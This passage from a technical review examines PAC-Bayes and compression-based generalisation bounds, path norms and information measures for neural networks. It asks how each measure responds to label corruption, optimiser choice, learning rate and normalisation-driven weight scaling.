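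Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got their lowest certificates by training the prior on one part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. The theorem allows this because the prior is still independent of the examples used in the bound. But if the first part already produces a good network, the posterior barely needs to differ from the prior. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, found that the KL divergence could then fall almost to zero, making the bound little more than a validation error plus a margin for sampling error. With 25,000 examples held back and a network of 11 million weights, their formula for that margin gives about 2.5 percentage points.

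Such a certificate should track label corruption well, because validation error on equally noisy labels rises with the share of corrupted labels. But a test set tracks corruption for the same reason, and the certificate would give no information about how the network had changed. García-Pérez and colleagues avoid data-dependent priors for similar reasons.

### Certificates from compressed networks

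Compression is another way to get a small KL divergence. Before seeing the data, an experimenter fixes a code that turns networks into strings of bits, and gives shorter strings a higher prior probability. A network with a code of *l* bits has a prior probability of roughly 2^(−*l*). The posterior can be that single network, without any noise, because the coded networks form a discrete list. Its KL divergence from the prior is *l* × ln 2 nats, plus a small term for encoding the length.

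Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this idea to networks compressed with standard tools, which set many weights to zero and round the others to a short list of values. Zhou and colleagues also added noise to the remaining weights, since a network that still works with noisy weights can be encoded less precisely. They obtained the first non-vacuous certificate for ImageNet, an upper bound of 96.5% on the error.

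Lotfi and colleagues compress the network during training. They write the weights as *w*₀ + *Pv*, where *w*₀ is the random initialisation, *P* is a fixed random matrix and *v* is a short list of *d* numbers. Only *v* is trained, and each of its entries takes one of *L* learned values. Common values get shorter codes, so the entries take about *d* × *H* bits, where *H* is the entropy of the values in bits. Storing the *L* values and their frequencies adds *L* × (16 + log₂ *d*) bits, with the logarithm rounded up.

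For example, 1,000 entries with seven possible values and an entropy of 2 bits need about 2,000 + 7 × 26, or roughly 2,200 bits. That is about 1,500 nats, however many weights the full network has. Lotfi and colleagues try different values of *d* and *L* and keep the best bound, adding a few bits to encode the choice. Their best MNIST network fits into 0.38 kilobytes, or about 2,100 nats.

The next table gives the lowest error certificates. The figures for Zhou et al. and Pérez-Ortiz et al. come from the comparison by Lotfi et al. Random guessing gives 90% error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet.

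| Source | Prior trained on data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | No | 46% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | No | 21.7% | 90.0% | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues | No | 11.6% | 58.2% | 93.5% |
| García-Pérez and colleagues | No | 31.5% | 73.8% | – |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Yes | 1.5% | 16.7% | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Yes | 1.4% | 16.6% | 40.9% |

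García-Pérez and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 bound, which is for a network with Gaussian noise, as the first non-vacuous bound for neural networks on that data set. However, Lotfi and colleagues had reached a bound of 58.2% three years earlier, though for a compressed network.

Both compression papers include random labels. Zhou and colleagues report that networks that overfit more need more bits under a fixed compression scheme. They also prove a limit that holds for any scheme. If a training method tends to overfit, the networks it produces must vary with the training set by at least a certain amount, so no code can give them short descriptions on average.

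Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, which destroys their relationship to the images just as redrawing all of them does. They trained a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, each with 500,000 weights, over a range of values for *d*. Every certificate was 100%. The networks could not fit the shuffled labels when *d* was small, and once *d* was large enough for them to do so, the compressed network took more space than the training data. The labels alone, 50,000 of them from ten classes, take about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, to list.

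As in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, the certificate separates true from random labels but gives no information about the levels of corruption in between. Lotfi and colleagues report no results for partly corrupted data sets. A bound of 58% on true labels could reach its ceiling of 100% well before all the labels were random, and further corruption would then leave it unchanged.

### Training error and KL divergence in compression bounds

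Lotfi and colleagues use their bounds to explain generalisation. They argue that real data have structure, so networks that fit them can be compressed, and that compressible networks generalise. Zhang and Louis tested this account in 2025 by plotting each part of the bound against training set size. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the KL divergence hardly changed as the training set grew. The compressed network's training error was large and rose with the number of examples until it was close to the network's test error.

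For large training sets, then, most of the bound comes from the compressed network's training error, whereas the original networks usually reach almost zero training error. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound arguably reflects the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalises.

The flat KL divergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because fixing *d* nearly guarantees it. Zhang and Louis set *d* to 3,500 or 10,000 in their CIFAR-10 runs. With 3,500 entries at 2 bits each, the code takes about 7,000 bits whether the training set has 1,000 images or 50,000. The KL divergence *per example* still falls, from about 4.9 nats to 0.1, which is why the compressed network's training and test errors converge. Lotfi and colleagues' method adapts to the data mainly by choosing a new *d* for each problem, so fixing *d* removes most of its ability to adapt.

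The large training error is a more serious problem for the explanation. Lotfi and colleagues had already conceded part of it in 2022. They note that their bounds favour smaller models although larger ones tend to generalise better, and they leave open whether a compressed network's performance can bound that of the uncompressed one. They claim only that compressibility implies generalisation, not the reverse. García-Pérez and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes in its current state will explain why deep learning works.

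The decomposition also suggests that corrupted labels would raise a compression bound through its training error. With *d* fixed, the code can grow only a little, so a network that cannot memorise the wrong labels must make training errors on them. The rise in the bound would be a correct response for a certificate, but the original network responds differently, by changing its weights to fit the wrong labels.

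### Certificates for networks without noise

Derandomised bounds apply to the trained network itself, without added noise or compression. One example is the 2017 margin bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli, McAllester and Srebro, whose proof requires noise small enough to leave the scores nearly unchanged on every possible input.

*De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) relaxes this by bounding how often noise greatly changes the margin. It also tests the bound at intermediate levels of corruption. As the percentage of random labels grew, the bound rose along with test error and stayed above it. Its three main components also rose: the length of the weight vector, a measure of the loss's curvature, and the share of training examples with small margins. This is better evidence than a comparison of only true and fully random labels, though a loose bound can easily stay above the test error.

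Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, point out that this approach's allowance for large changes in the margin doesn't shrink as the training set grows, so some of the looseness remains even with unlimited data. Their own method starts by calculating exactly how much removing the noise adds to the bound. They subtract the average loss of the noisy copies from the central network's loss, once on new data and once on the training data. The extra term in the bound is the first difference minus the second.

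Dziugaite and Roy's errors for true labels roughly illustrate the extra term, with the original network standing in for the centre of the posterior. Removing the noise lowers the test error from 3.4% to 1.8%, or 1.6 points, and the training error from 2.8% to 0.1%, or 2.7 points. The extra term is the difference between these changes, 1.1 points. Nobody can measure the change in error on unseen data exactly, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound the term using the steepness and curvature of the network's scores.

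Their proof applies only to smooth losses and smooth networks, which excludes the ReLU networks in most of the experiments described so far. They compare their bounds with earlier ones on linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer, and test a related training penalty on CIFAR-10. They do not list random labels among the conditions.

*A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks* (2022) studies networks whose architecture builds in symmetries such as rotation. It compares bounds after training on real and random labels, using rotated versions of MNIST and a synthetic two-class problem. The bound was always higher for random labels. Networks trained on random labels had the generalisation error expected from guessing, which is 90% for MNIST and 50% for the two-class problem.

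### Random labels as a check on a proof

The random-label test is useful for assessing a recent claim. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports certificates of 8.8% to 9.4% for convolutional networks on MNIST that do not depend on the number of weights. It replaces the KL divergence between distributions over weights with one between distributions over data sets. To compute this divergence, Vashishtha divides the space of images into 256 cells and counts the training images in each.

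These counts don't depend on the labels, so the penalty is the same for true and random labels. For all six networks in the main experiment, the reported certificate is the training error plus 8.7 percentage points. A network that had memorised random labels would have a training error close to zero and a certificate of about 9%. Its error on new random labels would be 90%, so the certificate cannot be valid.

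The error in the proof is the step that replaces the full divergence with the one computed from the cells. Processing data cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the two distributions over weights is at most the full divergence between the distributions over data sets. But grouping the data into cells discards information, so the divergence computed from the cells can be smaller than either. With a single cell it is zero, and the theorem would imply that training and test error are almost equal for any network. The main experiments use only true labels, for which the six test errors are between 0.8% and 7.7% and the certificates happen to lie above them.

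## How the measures move as more labels are corrupted

Path norms and weight-based PAC-Bayes measures can be computed for any trained network, whereas certificates like Dziugaite and Roy's need a specially optimised posterior or a compressed network. But the measures' values are usually far too large to guarantee anything, so only experiments can show whether they track the amount of label corruption. The first experiments, in 2017, suggested that they do. In sweeps published in 2025, the result depended on the optimiser and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

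### True and random labels on subsets of CIFAR-10

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a convolutional network on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. The network was a version of VGG, a design that stacks convolutional layers without skip connections. It had eight convolutional layers, two fully connected layers, batch normalisation and dropout. They trained it using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They stopped training when the average cross-entropy loss fell below 0.0001, well after training error reached zero.

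Neyshabur and colleagues expected the measures to be higher for networks trained on random labels than for networks trained on true ones. They also expected the measures to grow almost in proportion to the number of randomly labelled images, since a network must memorise each random label separately. With true labels, adding images should raise the measures only a little, because a network that has learned the real pattern already fits most of the new images.

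All four norms tested were higher for random labels than for true labels at every training set size: the ℓ1 and ℓ2 path norms, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and the product of their spectral norms, each divided by the margin. The difference widened as the training set grew, most clearly for the ℓ2 path norm and the Frobenius product. The widening was less clear for the ℓ1 path norm, which has the better guarantee because its bound doesn't depend on width.

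The strict stopping rule kept the margin well above zero, so no network could get a huge value merely from dividing by a tiny margin. If the average loss is below 0.0001, fewer than 5% of the training examples can have a loss above 0.002. A loss below 0.002 requires a margin of at least 6.2, so the 5th-percentile margin was at least 6.2 for both true and random labels. This assumes that the loss and the margins come from the same network, without dropout.

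Worst-case sharpness sometimes gave the wrong order, which Neyshabur and colleagues attribute to "networks of smaller size". But they list a single VGG design and several training set sizes for this experiment, so the training sets may have been smaller, not the networks.

Their plots of expected sharpness against KL divergence got the order right, and they moved much more with training set size when the labels were random. For these plots, the noise in each weight *w* had standard deviation α(10|*w*| + 1), and the value of α varied along the curve. The KL divergence was then

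(1/α²) × Σ (*w*/(10|*w*| + 1))².

With this choice, no weight can add more than 0.01/α², however large it becomes. Increasing a weight from 0.1 to 1 multiplies its contribution by 3.3, compared with 100 if the noise had a fixed size. Training that only enlarges the weights therefore affects the measure less. The measure isn't a valid certificate, because its prior uses the same noise levels as the posterior, which depend on the trained weights.

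### Clean images mixed with randomly labelled ones

In their second test, Neyshabur and colleagues added varying numbers of randomly labelled images, called the confusion set, to 10,000 correctly labelled ones. As the confusion set grew, test error rose, and the norms generally did too. Sharpness alone was again a poor measure of generalisation. It did better when combined with KL divergence, since at a fixed expected sharpness the networks with higher test error had larger norms.

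This test covers more than two levels of label corruption, but it also changes the size of the training set. With 10,000 added images, half the examples have random labels and the training set has doubled. A measure that only grew with the number of examples would pass. The first experiment provides a partial control, because the norms grew less with training set size when the labels were true. A closer control would add the same number of correctly labelled images to the original 10,000.

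The measures that succeeded on these tests did not do as well when network width varied. On MNIST, wider perceptrons had lower test error, but the ℓ1 path norm rose beyond 128 hidden units. The ℓ2 path norm seemed to do better until Neyshabur and colleagues accounted for the width factor in its bound. They concluded that there was "no clear choice yet", although some combination of norms and expected sharpness seemed to capture much of the behaviour.

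### Why two end points are a weak test

A measure unrelated to generalisation has an even chance of ranking one pair of networks correctly. Testing four norms provides less evidence than four independent tests would, because all four tend to grow with the weights.

A more serious problem is that random labels take longer to fit, and longer training can raise many norms and distances whether or not they are related to test error. The number of training steps would probably have passed every label test from 2017, since it should also grow with the number of random labels and the size of the confusion set.

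Two end points also don't show the shape of the curve between them. A measure could rise sharply with the first few wrong labels and then stay flat, or fall at first and rise again later.

Testing several corruption levels shows how the measures change as more labels are corrupted, but it doesn't control for training effort, which also increases. To separate the effect of corruption from that of training effort, an experimenter also has to change the training method while keeping the labels fixed, and compare the effects.

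Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, call the 2017 study "primarily qualitative" and test its central idea numerically. They take pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and count how often that network has the larger generalisation gap. This avoids the need for a formula to combine the two quantities. The path norm is one of their four measures of complexity. Their results are fairly favourable to the idea, but they deliberately use the original labels and vary the training settings, so the study does not show that sharpness and complexity together track label corruption.

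### Path norms across a range of corruption

Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections, on 10,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They merged its ten classes into two. For each combination of optimiser and learning rate, they increased the label corruption and plotted the measures alongside test error.

The experiments used two optimisers, SGD with momentum and Adam. Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. The table gives the results for the path norm and PACBAYES_ORIG, the PAC-Bayes measure that uses the distance of the weights from zero.

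| Measure | Optimiser | Learning rate | Change as corruption increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | SGD with momentum | 0.001 | Falls, with values between 10,000 and 100,000 |
| Path norm | SGD with momentum | 0.1 | Rises from near zero |
| Path norm | Adam | 0.01 and 0.001 | Opposite trends at the two rates |
| PACBAYES_ORIG | Adam | 0.01 | Rises from about 3.6 to 4.7 |
| PACBAYES_ORIG | Adam | 0.001 | Shallow U around 8 |
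| PACBAYES_ORIG | SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Nearly flat at 12 to 13 |

A measure of generalisation should rise as more labels are corrupted, because corruption makes generalisation worse. The path norm fell instead when networks were trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, which is an ordinary setting. At a learning rate of 0.1 it rose as it should, and someone who had seen only that run would have concluded that the path norm measures the difficulty of the data.

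Path norms differ even more in level than in trend. Under SGD, a network trained on fairly clean labels at the lower learning rate had a path norm in the tens of thousands, while one trained on heavily corrupted labels at the higher learning rate had a path norm close to zero. These values differ by several orders of magnitude, and comparing them would wrongly suggest that the network trained on cleaner labels generalises worse.

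Depth accounts for some of this range. If the weights in every layer are 10% larger, the value of a path through ten layers grows by a factor of 2.6, and that of a path through 50 layers by a factor of 117. To compensate, Cheng and colleagues take a root of the path norm, and the degree of the root depends on the number of layers. A 50th root turns values between 10,000 and 100,000 into values between 1.20 and 1.26. But taking a root preserves the order of the values, so a path norm that falls as more labels are corrupted still falls after the root is taken.

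A path norm near zero on corrupted labels doesn't contradict the theory. Zhang and Louis computed the ℓ2 path norm, whose bound also includes a factor of √*H* for each hidden layer of width *H*. In a layered network with 49 hidden layers of at least 64 units, these factors multiply to more than 10^44, so the bound can be large even when the norm is near zero. When the norm is large, the bound is vacuous even without the width factors. The theorem doesn't require the path norm to rise with label corruption in either case.

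### Do PAC-Bayes measures ignore corruption?

Zhang and Louis describe the weight-based PAC-Bayes measures as "typically *insensitive*" to label corruption in standard set-ups, but their curves only partly support this. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, PACBAYES_ORIG rose steadily by about 30%. PACBAYES_INIT, which uses the distance from the initial weights, grew strongly in the same setting and only mildly with SGD. "Insensitive" does fit the PACBAYES_ORIG curve for SGD, which is flat. The U-shaped curve responds to corruption, but in the wrong direction for part of the range. Elsewhere they say the relationship is often "insensitive or contradictory", which describes the three curves better.

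PACBAYES_ORIG contains a square root, so the KL divergence per example is about twice the square of the measure's value. A 30% rise in the measure therefore corresponds to a rise of about 69% in the KL divergence per example. The next table shows the converted values, ignoring the small constants in the formula.

| Setting | PACBAYES_ORIG | KL divergence per example |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, rate 0.01, least corruption | 3.6 | 26 nats |
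| Adam, rate 0.01, most corruption | 4.7 | 44 nats |
| Adam, rate 0.001 | About 8 | About 128 nats |
| SGD, rate 0.01 | 12 to 13 | 288 to 338 nats |

With Adam at 0.01, corruption added about 18 nats per example. Recording a random binary label takes only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the increase was about 26 times what completely random labels require. Most of the increase must come from how training stored the labels, or from other changes in the weights.

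The same arithmetic shows why the SGD curve could be flat. When the measure is 12.5, the KL divergence is already about 312 nats per example. Adding 0.69 nats per example for the labels would raise the measure by only 0.014, which would be invisible on a plot. A flat curve is therefore compatible with the network having memorised every random label.

The theorem doesn't force PACBAYES_ORIG to rise either. For fully random labels with two classes, it requires a value of only about 0.4, compared with 0.8 for ten classes. All the observed values were at least nine times 0.4, even on the cleanest labels.

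The choice of training method affected PACBAYES_ORIG more than label corruption did. At a learning rate of 0.01, switching from Adam to SGD multiplied the measure by more than 3 on clean labels. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 roughly doubled it. Corrupting the labels multiplied it by 1.3 at most in these curves. As a result, the value was about 12 for a network trained with SGD on true labels, but below 5 for one trained with Adam on heavily corrupted labels.

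PACBAYES_ORIG follows corruption within one favourable training set-up, but across set-ups its value mainly reflects how the network was trained. This is more damaging than insensitivity to corruption would be. The marginal-likelihood PAC-Bayes bound in the same study rose smoothly with corruption, and it doesn't depend on the optimiser.

### Information stored in the weights

An earlier experiment gave a more favourable result for a related measure, the estimated amount of information a network's weights contain about its training set. In *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a perceptron with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 at several levels of label corruption. As corruption increased, the estimate kept rising while test accuracy fell sharply and training accuracy changed little.

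The underlying quantity is the mutual information between the weights and the training set. If we drew many training sets from the same source and trained on each, this would be the average KL divergence between the distribution of weights that results from one training set and the distribution averaged over all of them. It is zero if the weights are unrelated to the data. For error rates, a theorem by Xu and Raginsky limits the average generalisation gap to √(mutual information/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of training examples. This resembles the square-root PAC-Bayes bound, but it applies to the average over possible training sets rather than to the particular one used.

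Nobody can retrain a network on unlimited new data sets, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Assume that both distributions are Gaussian and have proportional covariances. The information is then proportional to a squared distance between their centres, in which some directions count more than others.
2. Weight the directions by the Fisher information matrix, which is large in directions where the loss gradients are large.
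3. Estimate the result from training batches. For each batch, multiply the gradient by the change in the weights, add up over all the weights and square the total. Average over the batches and multiply by *n*.

If the sum in the last step is typically 0.02, for example, 50,000 training examples give an estimate of 50,000 × 0.0004 = 20.

The last step makes the estimate depend on how far training has progressed. Once a network fits its training labels with high confidence, the loss gradients and the estimate are both close to zero, even though the memorised labels are still in the weights. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST runs, the estimate rose sharply during the first iterations, then declined until it fluctuated near zero. Corrupted labels take longer to fit, so networks trained on them may simply have had larger gradients when they were measured. Nearly constant training accuracy doesn't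 rule this out, because the loss can keep falling after accuracy has levelled off.

The estimate also isn't a certificate, because its reference weights come from an initial round of training on the data. In addition, the published formula takes the root mean square of each weight's recent values, which loses the weight's sign, so a weight that stays at −0.05 counts as having moved by 0.1.

Wang and colleagues also trained on random labels alone and varied the number of images. As the set grew, test accuracy stayed at 10%, while training accuracy and the estimated information both fell. They write in the text that the gap between training and test accuracy widened, but it must have shrunk, as they state in the caption, since training accuracy fell and test accuracy did not. The measure therefore correctly fell with the gap. In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, the norms grew with the number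 of random labels, because those networks were trained until they fitted all of them.

Wang and colleagues also found that the measure followed the generalisation gap as they varied network width and batch size, and they tracked the measure while training a larger VGG network. But they varied label corruption only for the small perceptron, and they did not repeat that experiment with several optimisers and learning rates, the test that revealed the path norm's weakness.

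### Sweeps from 2026

Studies of other measures have found clear trends with corruption, although the result can depend on when and how the experimenter measures. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) track the gradients that individual training examples produce in a network's last layer and calculate their effective rank, which is roughly the number of distinct directions across which the gradients spread. The effective rank is 10 if the variation is equally divided among ten directions, and close to 1 if one direction accounts for nearly all of it.

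Wrong labels tend to add new directions, since each conflicts with the general pattern in its own way. In Bathula and Joshi's experiments, the highest effective rank reached during training rose steadily with corruption, from about 29 with clean labels to 97 with 60% corruption. They replace labels only with wrong ones, so 60% of the labels are wrong. If replacements were drawn uniformly at random from all ten classes, about 67% of labels would have to be replaced to make as many wrong.

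However, the effective rank peaks while the network is memorising the wrong labels and collapses once it has fitted them. The clear trend is in the peak, which an experimenter can find only by monitoring the whole training run, whereas path norms and PAC-Bayes measures are normally computed from the final weights. The effective rank also lacks a generalisation bound, so it is at best a correlate of generalisation.

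*A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) studies persistence, a summary of the shape formed by a network's internal activations for different images. It uses CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling mistakes. When the activations were normalised for scale, the correlation between persistence and the share of wrong labels was about 0.93. Without normalisation it was 0.30, which was not statistically significant.

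In a comparison of two kinds of artificial label noise, unnormalised persistence was lower for random relabelling than for the other kind after 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the data), but higher after 50. This reversal occurred in all eight repetitions. An experimenter could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same networks, depending on when they stopped training.

Generalisation is easier to bound with held-out examples. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (2026) tests six information-based bounds on telling 4s from 9s in MNIST, with 5%, 10% or 15% of the labels flipped. The experimenters draw twice as many examples as they need, choose half at random for training and repeat the choice many times. The bounds depend on how much the losses reveal about which examples were used for training. For error rates, five of the six bounds were close to the generalisation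 gap at all three flip rates, and the sixth was about 1.6 to 1.9 times the gap. The method needs many training runs and the losses on the unused examples, so it is closer to estimating test error directly than to estimating generalisation from one network's weights.

The derandomised margin bound from 2020 rose with the percentage of random labels. It is still one of the few PAC-Bayes bounds shown to do so on ordinary networks. Like the information measure, it needs testing across optimisers before anyone can attribute the rise to the labels alone.

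### Why the 2017 and 2025 results differ

The two studies of path norms differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Neyshabur and colleagues | Zhang and Louis |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG type, 10 layers of weights | ResNet-50 |
| Data | Subsets of CIFAR-10, ten classes | 10,000 FashionMNIST images, two classes |
| Labels | All true or all random, plus the mixed sets | A range of corruption levels |
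| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | SGD with momentum, and Adam |
| Learning rate for path norms | 0.01 | 0.001 and 0.1 with SGD, 0.001 and 0.01 with Adam |
| Margin | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
| Plotted ℓ2 path norm | Squared norm divided by squared margin | Norm divided by √*n*, with and without the margin |

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that Neyshabur and colleagues tested only one training setting, SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. Zhang and Louis found that, as more labels are corrupted, the path norm falls at a learning rate of 0.001 and rises at 0.1, so the trend must reverse somewhere in between. If it reverses below 0.01, both results would be correct for the settings tested, and the rise reported in 2017 would hold for one training method but not in general.

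The experiments also differ in how much the networks must memorise. Fully random labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images contain about 115,000 nats of information, compared with 6,900 for Zhang and Louis's 10,000 two-class images. The effect of corruption should therefore have been easier to detect in the larger of the 2017 experiments, and Neyshabur and colleagues did find that the difference between true and random labels grew with the number of images. A weak effect could explain a flat or erratic curve in 2025, but not why the path norm clearly rises with corruption at one learning rate and falls at another.

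Stopping rules may matter more. For the runs behind their numerical scores, Zhang and Louis stopped training either at zero training error or when the cross-entropy loss fell below 0.01. A loss below 0.01 guarantees a 10th-percentile margin of only about 2.3, whereas the 5th-percentile margin in 2017 was at least 6.2. Zero training error guarantees only that the margins are positive. Networks trained on different labels could therefore stop with very different margins, and dividing by a tiny margin would magnify small differences. This can affect the path norm divided by the margin, but the trend in the undivided path norm also reverses.

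Batch normalisation could affect both versions, because it lets training enlarge or shrink the weights before it without changing the network's predictions. Neyshabur and colleagues merged the normalisation into neighbouring layers before computing their norms, so that this rescaling could not affect them. Zhang and Louis refer readers to *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* for such details. Any difference between the two studies in this step would matter more in the deeper ResNet-50 than in VGG, because errors of scale multiply from layer to layer.

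The remaining differences in the formulas are unlikely to matter. The choice of margin percentile made little difference in 2017. Taking a square root doesn't change whether a curve rises or falls, and neither does dividing by √*n* when every network has the same number of training examples.

Repeating the 2017 comparison at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1, with the same VGG network, data and stopping rule, would separate these explanations. If changing the rate also reversed which labels gave the higher path norm in this setup, the learning rate would be enough to explain the disagreement. If the norm stayed higher for random labels at both rates, the cause would more likely be the architecture, the data or the way the studies computed the norm.

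## Why the measures change when test error does not

Changing the learning rate could reverse the path norm's response to corrupted labels, although it had little effect on test error. This is partly because training keeps changing a network's weights after the predictions have stopped changing.

### Norm growth after interpolation

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the margin, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A loss of 0.01 needs a margin of 4.6, and a loss of 0.0001 needs 9.2. Doubling every score is enough to get from the first loss to the second, and it doesn't change any prediction. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that comparing the raw norms of networks from different optimisers is meaningless, because all the norms would go to infinity if training continued.

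Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out this growth for linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, on data that such a classifier can fit perfectly. For almost all data sets, the weights after *t* steps of gradient descent are

*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* × ln *t* + a remainder that stays bounded,

where *ŵ* is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. As the margins grow, the examples with the smallest ones contribute almost all of the gradient, and they determine the direction in which the weights grow. The direction converges, so the predictions settle, but the length never stops increasing. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, ln *t* doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, and the norm roughly doubles with it.

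In a network with many layers, a small increase in every weight can greatly increase the scores. In a 50-layer ReLU network without biases or normalisation, increasing every weight by 1.4% doubles the scores. It also doubles the path norm, but increases the length of the whole weight vector by only 1.4%.

Zhang and Louis tracked the path norm of a ResNet-50 as it trained on FashionMNIST, and continued training well past interpolation. At a learning rate of 0.01, SGD with momentum reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 epochs and Adam after about 114.

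| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm during training |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | About 500, then a slow decline |
| Adam | 0.01 | Climbs from about 0.01 to 1, and continues to rise after interpolation |
| Adam | 0.001 | Drops rapidly, then rises moderately after interpolation |

Test error was on a similar scale in all three runs. Zhang and Louis suggest that the measures keep growing after interpolation, and that Adam increases this growth while SGD limits it.

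Their measurements fit this explanation only partly. If larger scores had raised the path norm under Adam, the margin would have grown in proportion, and the path norm divided by the margin would have stayed level. Instead, this ratio rose in step with the path norm. The inverse margin, which they also tracked at a learning rate of 0.01, fell early in training under both optimisers and then hardly changed, so something must have increased the path norm without increasing the scores.

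### Normalisation and the scale of the weights

Normalisation layers can allow the measures to change when test error does not. Batch normalisation takes a unit's weighted sums over a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the sums for three images are 2, 4 and 6, the mean is 4, the standard deviation is 1.63 and the results are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 changes the sums to 20, 40 and 60, but the results stay the same.

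A network with three layers of weights and normalisation after the first two makes the same predictions if all its weights are multiplied by 10. Normalisation cancels the change in the first two layers, and the change in the last layer multiplies every score by 10, so the highest score stays the highest. Each path value is a product of three weights, so a path norm computed from the raw weights rises by a factor of 1,000. Dividing by the margin removes only the last layer's factor of 10 and leaves a factor of 100. With 50 layers, the raw path norm would rise by a factor of 10^50, and its ratio to the margin by 10^49.

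Merging batch normalisation into the preceding layer's weights stops the measures from changing when those weights are rescaled. If weights of 1 and 2 become 10 and 20, the standard deviation that batch normalisation divides by also rises, from 1.63 to 16.3, so the merged weights stay the same. Layer normalisation, a common alternative, recalculates its statistics for every input, so it has no fixed divisor to merge.

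Normalisation also changes how the weights grow during training. Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, consider networks whose function does not depend on the scale of their weights. They use the facts that the gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector, because rescaling all the weights leaves the loss unchanged, and that doubling the weights halves the gradient.

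By Pythagoras' theorem, a perpendicular step of length *s* increases the length of the weight vector from *L* to √(*L*² + *s*²). Every plain gradient step therefore lengthens the vector, unless weight decay shrinks it again. A hundred such steps, each a tenth as long as the initial vector, increase its length by 41%. The norm of such weights therefore depends partly on how far the optimiser has moved them.

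Differences in step size may explain why Adam and SGD behave differently after interpolation. SGD's steps shrink with the gradient, so they almost vanish once the network fits its labels with confidence. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its steps can stay large when the gradient is tiny. In Zhang and Louis's runs, the length of the weight vector kept rising after interpolation under Adam and stayed level under SGD. PACBAYES_ORIG and PACBAYES_INIT did the same. The slow decline of the path norm under SGD needs another explanation, such as weight decay.

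The norm may not settle at a stable value even with weight decay. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (Amin, Chang and Khanna, 2026) gives an exact solution for a small regression model with normalisation. With a constant learning rate and weight decay, the point where the norm's growth and shrinkage balance is unstable, and the model shows recurrent behaviour instead of settling there. If deep networks do the same, their norms depend on when training stops, even under constant settings.

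### One function from two learning-rate schedules

Li and Arora used scale invariance to show that two very different training runs can produce the same functions. If the weights are *c* times larger, the gradient is *c* times smaller, but an update must be *c* times larger to turn the weight vector by the same angle, so the learning rate must be *c*² times larger. Weight decay multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step. A run that replaces weight decay with an exponentially increasing learning rate can therefore compute the same functions as the original run throughout training.

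They tried this on PreResNet32, a 32-layer residual network, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and grew by 48% per epoch. After 50 epochs of such growth, the learning rate would be over 300 million times its initial value, and the norm of the weights would be about 18,000 times that in the ordinary run.

Zhang and Louis proved a more general version in 2025. It starts from a run of SGD with momentum, a fixed learning rate η₀ and fixed weight decay. The experimenter chooses a number α below 1, within a range that depends on these settings, and starts a second run with a learning rate of

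η₀ × α^(−2*t*−1)

at step *t*, and with weight decay that changes over time according to a matching formula. If the network is scale invariant, the weights in the second run are exactly α^(−*t*) times those in the first, so both runs compute the same function at every step. Li and Arora's schedule is the special case in which the matching weight decay is zero.

With α = 0.9995, which common settings allow, the norm of the weights is 149 times larger after 10,000 steps. This makes the raw path norm through three such layers 3.3 million times larger, although the network still computes the same function.

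The accompanying experiment used a fully connected network on MNIST. Zhang and Louis put normalisation after every hidden layer and froze the last layer, which made all the trainable weights scale invariant. They then made the learning rate grow faster, with and without weight decay. The path norms and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while test error stayed close to 10%.

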